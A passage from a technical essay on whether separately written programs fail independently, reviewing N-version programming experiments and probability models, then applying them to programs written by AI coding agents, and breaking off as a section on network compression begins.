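where A and B are the failures that the two faults cause. D is 1 if the failures are independent, higher if they coincide more often than that, and lower if they coincide less often. The values ranged from far above 1 to far below it, well outside the 95% limits for independence. Most of the high values came from known problems in the requirements. The low ones had a neat explanation. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Since the correct answer is never both, the two could not fail on the same input. Kelly had cited the original project as evidence that independence can hold,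 but its faults, taken pair by pair, showed strong dependence in both directions.

### The NASA experiment and its repetition

The NASA experiment is the most important of the later tests, partly because Kelly and Knight both worked on it. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, even after some of the sensors fail. The programs went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before the main run, so the complaint about 200 inputs does not apply. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method was also close to the one used at UCLA.

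The programs still failed together often. Cai and colleagues report 21,173 coincident failures of two versions and 372 of three or more, with up to eight versions failing at once. They also report a total of almost 100,000 failures across all versions, which allows a rough check on independence. If the versions failed independently, we would expect T failures over n inputs to include at most T²/2n shared failures, counted by pairs, however the failures were spread over the programs. Here that limit is about 5,400, roughly a quarter of the number observed.

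Bishop reports that many of the faults were nearly identical and came from misunderstanding the specification or the problem. Two different faults also produced many coincident failures. Both were in the code that detects broken sensors, so they tended to take effect when a sensor's status changed.

The critics could reasonably object that the first NASA specification contained mistakes. Bishop notes that teams sent in an average of 150 questions each. For a later study of an automatic landing system, Lyu and He (1993), in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm*, revised the earlier specification and formed 15 teams from 40 students. Those teams sent in an average of 11 questions each. By Bishop's count, seven of 12 versions in that study had no known faults after one acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. This is good evidence that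 the UCLA process, together with heavier testing, leaves fewer faults to coincide.

The Hong Kong study comes closest to the comparison that Knight and Leveson asked for, in which the task stays the same and the development process changes. In 2002, 34 teams of four students wrote the NASA program again, in C instead of Pascal, from a corrected specification. After each version had gone through about 1,200 acceptance tests, coincident failures occurred on 0.06% of inputs, compared with about 2.3% in the NASA experiment. This is a large improvement, although the comparison was hardly controlled, since the programmers, language and specification had all changed and 17 years had passed.

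Thirty of the 34 programs made no mistakes in 100,000 inputs. Version 22 failed 618 times, version 29 failed 2,760 times, version 34 failed 1,351 times and version 32 failed twice. Multiplying their failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, gives an expected total of about 63 shared failures. Cai and colleagues counted 57, which is close to that total, but the counts for individual pairs don't fit independence.

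| Pair of versions | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as independence predicts, while versions 22 and 29 never did. The kind of input explains most of this. Version 22 failed mainly when another sensor broke during the run, and version 29 failed only in conditions outside the normal operating states. If we assume independence within each kind of input and add up the expected joint failures of versions 22 and 34, the total rises from 8 to about 24, almost exactly the number observed. Cai and colleagues also point out that version 34 was a poor program, with some results written in by hand for particular test cases. Without it, there would have been no coincident failures.

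Some of the mistakes that acceptance testing caught in the Hong Kong project had also occurred in the NASA experiment, even though the two groups worked far apart and in different programming languages. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. Programmers in both projects also made errors in the display module, one of the easiest parts of the task.

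All these experiments are small. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, argues that a few dozen programs for a single problem are enough for exploration but not for statistical relevance. He used more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming contest, covering over 1,500 problems, and found that unreliable programs failed almost independently. Contest entries are very different from aircraft software, because they are short and entrants could resubmit after a wrong answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that separately written programs always fail together.

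### What the human experiments establish

The critics did not overturn the finding. In the two experiments that ran around a million inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and one of those experiments had a leading critic among its authors. The critics were right that careful specification and testing can make coincident failures rare. This works largely by leaving fewer faulty programs, and in Hong Kong the few that remained still did not fail independently when compared in pairs. The size of the excess also varies too much between tasks and pairs for Knight and Leveson's factor of ten to serve as a general correction. An engineer has to measure how often two versions fail together, because it cannot be calculated from their separate failure rates.

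## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that whenever some inputs are harder than others, programs written in complete isolation still fail together, on average, more often than independence predicts. The two researchers, at NASA's Langley Research Center, published this in January 1985, which gave a reason to expect the results that Knight and Leveson first presented a few months later.

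### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Programmers could write many different programs from one specification, and some are more likely to be written than others. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. If 5% of these programs mishandle a particular radar track, θ is 0.05 for that track. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood and colleagues, who call it difficulty, point out that it depends on the development process as well as the input, because a different process makes different programs likely.

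The model assumes that a project draws its versions independently from the population. Inputs also arrive at random, according to a fixed pattern of use. The probability that two versions both fail then follows in three steps:

1. Fix an input x. Each version fails on it with probability θ(x). The versions are separate draws, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
2. Let the input vary. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ weighted by how often each input occurs. Two versions both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of the squares.
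3. The variance of θ, which measures how widely it varies, is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If we assumed independence, we would predict only the term (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately written versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

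This is consistent with step 1, which assumes independence only for a known input. When we don't know which input has arrived, one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other version more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, because they are tossed under the same condition, even though neither coin influences the other.

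### How large the effect can be

Suppose that θ is 0.05 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, two would both fail with probability 0.0005², or 2.5 times in ten million. Under the model, the probability is 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, or 2.5 times in 100,000, which is 100 times higher.

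If one version fails, the input must belong to the hard 1%, where the other version fails 5% of the time. That is 100 times its overall failure rate of 0.0005. The factor of 100 comes entirely from how concentrated the failures are, which we can see by keeping the overall rate fixed and changing the share of hard inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Joint failures per ten million inputs | Compared with independence |
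|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 1 time |
| 10% | 0.005 | 25 | 10 times |
| 1% | 0.05 | 250 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,000 times |
| 0.05% | 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 times |

In the last row, every program fails on the same inputs, so a second version adds nothing. A second version helps in every other row, though much less than independence predicts in all but the first. When 1% of inputs are hard, it makes total failure 20 times rarer. The University of Washington lecture slide *Probably not* therefore gives the wrong impression when it describes the possible benefit of N-version programming as additive, not multiplicative. Under the model, the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied, but the improvement can still be large.

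Inputs don't need to be very hard to make programs fail together more often than they would by chance. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is about two in 10,000. Their figures imply that two versions would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A designer would need 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence, to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion.

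Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions of difficulty because nobody had measured one. Their theorem proves that variation in difficulty causes dependence, but it does not show how much difficulty varies in real software. Knight and Leveson blur this distinction in their reply to critics. They write that Eckhardt and Lee had shown that even small probabilities of correlated failures substantially reduce the benefit, but that conclusion rests on the invented distributions.

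In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of the 27 versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 35 times the 0.36 or so expected if failures were independent. The model would give about the same ratio if all the failures were spread evenly over 3% of the inputs. A real project can't make this estimate in advance, because the estimate requires many versions of the same program.

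### Averages and particular pairs

The theorem describes the average over all pairs of programs a project might have drawn. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on separate sets of inputs, even if the population they come from has constant difficulty. Observing one such pair would not refute the theorem.

For two finished programs A and B, Littlewood and colleagues give a similar formula:

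P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(ΩA, ΩB).

Here ΩA is 1 on inputs where A fails and 0 elsewhere, and ΩB is the same for B. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high on the same inputs and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. It can have either sign for a particular pair of programs, so one population of programs could produce both versions 8 and 20, where every failure of one was also a failure of the other, and version 24, which shared no failures with any Virginia version.

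Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average and assumes that difficulty varies, so it is too strong to say that separately written programs must fail dependently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) summarise the result in almost those words in the abstract of *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, leaving out both qualifications.

Using separate teams does not prove that the versions will fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much the independence assumption matters, using three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance could be anything from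 zero to about one in 100.

### Can two development methods do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended their model to forced diversity, where a project makes its teams use different languages, algorithms, tests or other methods. Each method makes some programs more likely than others, so methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, θA and θB.

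For a fixed input x, a version written by method A and one written by method B both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If they differ, the covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The pair would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, so multiplying the two failure rates would give a safe, pessimistic estimate of the joint failure rate.

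Doing better than independence is difficult. Suppose each method has θ equal to 0.05 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, but not necessarily on the same 1%. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the versions fail together 1.25 times in 100,000. That is half as often as two versions written with the same method, but still 50 times as often as independence predicts. Joint failures are rarer than independence predicts only if the methods share fewer than one in 100 of their hard inputs.

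In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report two calculations by Littlewood and Miller. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment by Knight and Paul Ammann that used deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment "rather a contrived one", and even that calculation needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other.

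The reactor-protection programs contained pairs of faults that could never cause failures together, and two of the Hong Kong versions shared no failures, although 17 would be expected under independence. These cases involve particular faults and programs, so they can't establish a negative covariance between methods, which would mean that programs written by one method tend to succeed where those written by the other fail.

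There is modest evidence that using different programming languages helps. Van der Meulen found that pairing programs in different languages improved reliability further, but not by much when the choice was between C, C++ and Pascal. Bishop concludes from earlier experiments that the choice of language has little to do with how many specification and design faults the versions share. A different language may prevent some coding mistakes without making a difficult geometry problem easier.

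### When forced diversity helps

Forced diversity can be useful even if the covariance isn't negative. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θA × θB] can't exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. If a manager has no reason to prefer two versions from method A over two from method B, one of each is at least as good on average, and usually better.

Two methods don't always do better than one when the versions' reliabilities stay the same, although Littlewood and colleagues write that they do. Suppose method A's programs fail with probability 0.0006 on one half of the inputs and 0.0004 on the other half. Method B's programs fail with probability 0.05 on 1% of inputs, all in the half that is harder for A, and never elsewhere. Both methods have an average failure rate of 0.0005. Two A versions fail together 2.6 times in ten million, an A version and a B version 3 times, and two B versions 250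 times. The mixed pair is therefore far better than two B versions but slightly worse than two A versions.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that, in a two-out-of-three majority vote, programs built by three different methods can do worse than programs all built by one. Suppose there are three rare kinds of input, each making up one in 1,000 inputs. Programs from method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those from method B on kinds 2 and 3, and those from method C on kinds 1 and 3. Three programs from method A give a wrong majority on two inputs in 1,000. With one program from each method, two of the three programs fail on each rare kind, so the majority is wrong on three inputs in 1,000.

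A manager also rarely knows which inputs each method handles badly. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers usually know which mistakes people tend to make with a method, but they can't work out from this how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. The same uncertainty affects systems whose channels measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. Different sensors are less likely to break down physically at the same time, but the programmers of both channels may still struggle with the same unusual plant conditions.

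### Different mistakes, same input

The models show that variation in difficulty makes programs fail together, but they don't explain what makes an input difficult. To find out, Brilliant and colleagues traced the failures in the launch-interceptor experiment back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently different errors produced correlated failures.

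These cases puzzled Knight and Leveson because some of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. They eventually found the connection in the series of calculations each program performs on a particular input. A special case can require care at several points in that series. For example, three points on a straight line form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and no circle passes through all three. One programmer might mishandle the angle and another the circle. The two mistakes would look unrelated in the code, but both programs could fail when the points line up.

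*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 redundant programs, also found that both conceptually related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures. Some of Knight and Leveson's programs did contain the same mistake, but removing every duplicated mistake would still leave the coincident failures that come from different ones. Summaries often leave out this distinction. For example, Shape of Code explains the correlation that Knight and Leveson found by saying that different implementations sometimes contained the same mistake.

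Knight and Ammann experimented with some of the same programs. When a program failed, they moved each radar point a small fixed distance in a random direction and ran the program again. The larger the distance, the less likely the program was to fail a second time. Littlewood and colleagues report that the probability of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Some faults therefore affect only a very narrow set of inputs, while others affect a region wide enough that small changes rarely prevent the failure.

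Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce faults that cause correlated failures. This fits Littlewood and Miller's model. A different compiler or computer may leave the difficulty function almost unchanged if the difficulty comes from the problem's geometry.

### When the task hides errors

Inputs can also be hard in the model's sense without being hard for programmers. Bishop and his colleagues found that many pairs of faults in the reactor-protection programs showed almost the same degree of dependence, although the faults had little in common and the programs used different input data.

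The explanation was a step in the task that combined several conditions with "or", so the output was true if any condition was true. If a program calculates one condition wrongly, the output can still be correct because another condition is true. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. Bishop calls this error masking and compares it to a shutter that hides mistakes. The shutter opens for both programs at the same time because both receive the same input.

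The worked example above also applies here. Suppose each program gets a condition wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other, but the rest of the conditions are all false on only 1% of inputs. Each program then fails visibly on 0.05% of inputs, and both fail on 0.0025%, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. In general, this ratio is about 1/P0, where P0 is the probability that the correct output is false. It doesn't depend on how often the programs make internal mistakes, which is why such different faults gave such similar results.

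Selecting a maximum or choosing between branches can hide errors in the same way. But masking can't explain all shared failures. Bishop notes that the NASA sensor task offered little scope for masking, yet its programs still often failed together.

### Separating the causes

A high value of θ can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Special cases and masking come from the task, so they can make programs fail on the same inputs even when the programmers understand the task and make different mistakes. Testers can look for special cases, and designers can reduce masking by comparing intermediate results as well as final outputs.

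Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs because their programmers share a misconception. The students who forgot that cosines lose precision near 180 degrees had the same gap in their knowledge, and working separately could not correct it. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Employing people with different expertise might help, provided that their weaknesses also differ.

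An ambiguous specification can mislead even an expert. Bishop identifies specifications as the major cause of common faults in most of the early experiments. In a German reactor study, they accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Ambiguity doesn't always cause shared failures, since teams may interpret the same sentence differently. Clarifying the specification is also a more direct remedy than adding another team to write another version. Knight and Leveson had corrected the ambiguities they knew of, so their result shows that programs can fail together without this cause.

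Shared reference material is harder to assess. Knight and Leveson's students were free to use the same textbooks. If several of them copied an unsuitable formula, the experiment can't distinguish that from a misconception each reached alone. An experimenter could separate the two by giving different groups different books and comparing their faults.

These influences can also violate the assumption that versions are independent draws. If every possible team works from the same flawed specification, θ already includes its effect. But some influences differ between projects and affect every team within a project. Suppose that in one project out of ten, the coordinator sends all teams a misleading answer, and half the programs then fail on a certain input. In the other projects, none do. Overall θ is 0.05 for that input, so the model predicts that two versions both fail on it with probability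 0.0025. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, which is ten times higher. A compressed network is much further from an independent draw, because it is made from another network's weights.

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the models to shared influences of this kind, including specification corrections and common test cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in using common tests, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

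## Does voting still help, and do programs written by AI agents fail independently?

Voting still helps. In every experiment that measured it, three programs voting failed less often on average than one program alone, although the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Programs written by AI agents don't fail independently either. On Knight and Leveson's task, they shared failures even more heavily than the students' programs did.

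### What voting gained with human programmers

In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson list three experiments that reported failure rates both for single versions and for groups of three.

| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 19 times |
| NASA and four universities | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 times |
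| Kelly | 0.27 | 0.20 | about 1.4 times |

In Knight and Leveson's data, the average version failed 698 times in a million and the average group of three failed 37 times, so voting removed about 95% of the failures. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected voting to reduce failures by a factor of more than 600 instead of 19.

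Kelly's result is much worse, but it is weak evidence about shared failures. If three versions each fail independently on 27% of inputs, the majority is wrong on about 18%, which is close to the 20% observed. Voting could not help much because his programs were so unreliable. Knight and Leveson add that his 100 inputs were not random and may have been chosen to cover difficult cases.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one?

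Three programs cost more than one, so a fair comparison would give the single program the whole budget. Hatton (1997) made that comparison in *N-version design versus one good version* and concluded that several versions were clearly better, especially where failures are expensive. If voting among three ordinary versions cuts failures by a factor of 19, a single program would have to be more than 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to beat them. Hatton judged that even the best development methods did not achieve this. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as designers aimed for higher reliability.

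Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, questioned that last step. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions one at a time and recalculated the gain from voting. It fell from 19 to 11 after one removal and to 7 after four, then rose unevenly to 47 after nine and 92 after 15. The early fall makes sense because the worst version mostly failed alone, so the other two members of a group could outvote it. The overall trend supports Hatton, but the later figures rest on very few failures. After 15 removals, only 12 versions remained, and six of them had never failed.

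The NASA data pointed the other way. That experiment ran its programs in six conditions, which differed in the sensor failures it simulated. In the three conditions where a single version failed on fewer than one input in 10,000, voting improved reliability only two to five times. In the two where single versions failed most, it improved reliability 64 and 12 times. (A plain average over the six conditions gives 0.006 for one version, as in the table above, but about 0.00045 for three, so the thirtyfold improvement may be too high.)

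This is weaker evidence against Hatton than it seems. The same 20 programs ran in all six conditions, so the comparison varies the inputs and not the quality of the programs. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. In their models, the dependence between versions can rise or fall as programs improve, so a growing advantage can't be counted on.

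Others disagree with Hatton. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes an analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who asked whether a team with limited time and money should build one reliable program or three that vote. He concluded that building one was almost always better. The experiments with human programmers can't settle this disagreement, because hardly any measured what the same effort would have achieved if spent on testing or mathematical proof.

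### Why testing can't confirm extreme reliability

All these gains come from programs that failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. Aircraft controls must be far more reliable, and Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing can confirm that they are. Suppose a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years. Distinguishing the system reliably from one that is ten times worse requires about three failures, which would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

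Extrapolating from the debugging record doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over five rounds of repair, and assumed the trend would continue. If it did, engineers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal operating speed.

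Independence can't be confirmed at this level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failures. An engineer who assumed independence might then calculate a failure rate for three versions that is more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for moderately reliable programs, but they can't confirm it for extremely reliable ones. According to Butler and Finelli, a choice between voting and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) must rest on extrapolation or on arguments that no experiment can check.

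### Knight and Leveson's task, with coding agents

Coding agents have made extra versions cheap to produce. A coding agent is a large language model (a neural network trained on text and code) connected to tools that let it write, run and correct programs. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave the launch-interceptor specification to five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, making 69 programs in total. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing decimal numbers. The instructions didn't suggest any algorithms.

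Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21 runs, 12 never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on the same million inputs and compared their results with those of a Python reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. As in 1986, a version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

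Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, compared with six of Knight and Leveson's 27. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.) The average failure rate was 0.0004, compared with 0.0007 for the students' versions. The comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random, whereas the 1986 inputs followed a pattern meant to resemble real use. The specification has also been public for decades, so some of the models' training data may have included solutions.

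Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts about 115. The z statistic is 29.2, which rules out chance. Knight and Leveson found a larger excess in 1986, when they observed 1,255 coincident failures and expected 127. This does not necessarily mean the dependence is milder here, because the count includes an input only once, whether two versions fail on it or 18 do.

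The published correlations and totals make it possible to work out how the failures were grouped.

| Number of versions | Failures in each | Inputs shared with other versions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 419 | The same 419 inputs |
| 1 | About 970 | Those 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | Those 419 |
| 2 | 10 | The same 10 inputs |
| 1 | About 430 | None |

Eighteen versions all failed on the same 419 inputs. Counting each pair of versions separately, the agents' programs had about 64,000 shared failures, roughly 550 times the 116 expected under independence. The students' programs had 4,550, or 35 times the number expected. By this measure, failures were much more strongly dependent among the agents' programs than among the students'.

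### The mistake behind the 419 failures

The shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the correct program reports that the points fit, and the faulty one, which uses the circle through all three, reports that they don't. Random inputs rarely expose the mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

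Ron and colleagues blame the specification too much. They attribute many of the shared failures to parts of it that are hard or ambiguous, and their conclusion refers more broadly to "specification weaknesses". But 419 of the 429 coincident failures come from a mistake on the circle condition, which is clear, and the agents got the geometry wrong. The real ambiguity that Ron and colleagues found is in two other conditions, which involve angles, so it can account for at most ten of the failures. A programmer can measure an angle on either side of a line, and the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a comparison function that rounds to six digits.

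The other faults included a wrong formula for a circle's radius, missing checks on whether a condition applied, and distances measured to a line segment instead of the whole line.

### Language, agent and model

Changing the language made little difference. Ron and colleagues tested each language separately and found the same 419 coincident failures in all three, compared with about 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code recalculated these figures, got slightly different results, and also found no significant difference between the languages.

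Coincident failures are 17 to 155 times as frequent as expected under independence within a single language, but only 3.7 times as frequent when all the programs are pooled. The lower ratio doesn't show that mixing languages helps, because pooling adds pairs of versions, which raises the expected number of coincident failures, while each of the 419 inputs still counts only once. The worst version alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected in the pooled data.

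A better comparison uses the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

| Pairs of versions | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs | No more overlap than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |
| Same agent | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agents | 158 | 55% | 32% |

Pairing programs from different agents helped somewhat, though more than half of those pairs still failed identically. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the model, because Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each ran only their own company's models. It also has just one program for each combination, so a second run might have produced different faults. The agents differed most clearly in quality. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed on any of the million inputs.

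### What voting gained for the agents' programs

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and no group failed more than 419 times. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

They also report that 11,844 groups, or 68%, never failed, compared with 27 of the 48 single versions, or 56%. A group with at least two flawless versions always has a correct majority, and 10,296 of the 11,844 groups are of this kind. The remaining groups, just 1,548, had two or more faulty versions, but voting still succeeded because those versions failed on different inputs.

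Much of the drop in the average also comes from a single program. The version with 10,469 failures produced more than half of all single-version failures, and on most of those inputs the other members of a group could outvote it. Without that version, voting would lower the average only from 173 failures to about 123, a factor of 1.4. For the students' programs, voting still lowered the average by a factor of 11 when their worst version was excluded.

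Voting did little about the circle mistake because so many versions shared it. The mistake affected 18 of the 48 versions, or 37.5%. A group of three fails on those 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members have the mistake, which is true of 31% of groups. With groups of five, the share that fail would drop only to 27%. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, these inputs have a difficulty of 0.375, and adding versions to a majority vote reduces failures slowly when difficulty is that close to one half.

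### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task can't show how often agents share mistakes in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three prompt styles, five times for each combination, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. They also discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, and tested the rest on ten ordinary inputs per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

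For each pair of programs, they measured how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs fail the same two of ten tests, their two shared failures are three standard deviations above the expected 0.4. The average over all pairs was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Some of this excess must come from some tests being harder than others, which the calculation ignores within each category, but shared failures make voting less reliable whatever their cause.

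To find out what the overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues defined a measure called redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program).

A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose three programs each fail two of ten tests. None passes every test, so their average reliability is 0. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass each test with probability 0.896 and all ten with probability 0.896¹⁰, so the expected gain from voting would be about 0.33. The researchers add up the actual gains over many groups and divide by the sum of the gains expected under independence. The result is 1 if voting gained as much as expected under independence and 0 if it gained nothing.

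| How the groups were formed | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting thus achieved less than half of the possible gain, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Mixing models helped most and changing the prompt hardly mattered. In absolute terms, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own count, in which only 68% of the retained programs passed every test. They may have averaged differently or left out the edge cases.)

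A more effective group wasn't always more reliable. Groups from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.92 against 0.90 for three versions, because strong models had more programs left after the filtering and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The most effective pairing was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.59 for three versions and 0.69 for five. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. With one pair of weak models, voting among five programs made the results worse.

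Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault, which was to rely on totals such as the size of a grid and ignore how its values were arranged. Because this shared fault caused failures on different inputs, voting could sometimes correct them. This differs from Knight and Leveson's finding that different faults can cause failures on the same input.

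The main limitation is that the study did not include the largest models available. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, so a group of better models might gain more from voting, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed alike. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, since real projects add ambiguity, but larger programs also leave more room for different designs.

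### What cheap versions change

Thomas (2026) discusses another project that used AI to write several versions of a program in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He recalls Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make similar mistakes, suggests that language models may have the same weakness, and wants more research before anyone relies on them for safety. Both 2026 studies support his concern. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, and changing the language or the prompt doesn't change what they learned.

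Cheap versions also weaken the old argument about budgets. Sha's team had to choose between one careful program and three hurried ones, but a team with coding agents can generate dozens and still spend most of its money on checking. It doesn't have to run them all in the finished system, because it can compare them before release. On the 419 inputs where 18 of the agents' programs failed, the other 30 gave the right answer, so this comparison would have revealed the circle mistake and let an engineer correct it.

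## How closely does a compressed network repeat the errors of the original?

On ordinary inputs, a moderately compressed network repeats most of the original's errors. But two networks trained separately on the same data also share most of their errors, so a large overlap does not show that the compressed network inherited its errors from the original. How many errors it can inherit depends on the compression method.

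### What each kind of compression keeps

The simplest method takes a finished network and rounds its weights. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use a plain version of it. They divide the weights into groups, find the smallest and largest weight in each group, and space the allowed values evenly between them. With b bits there are 2ᵇ allowed values, so the step between neighbours is

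s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1).

Each weight then moves to the nearest allowed value. For the five weights below, the range is 1.5, so the step at 4 bits is 1.5/15 = 0.1.

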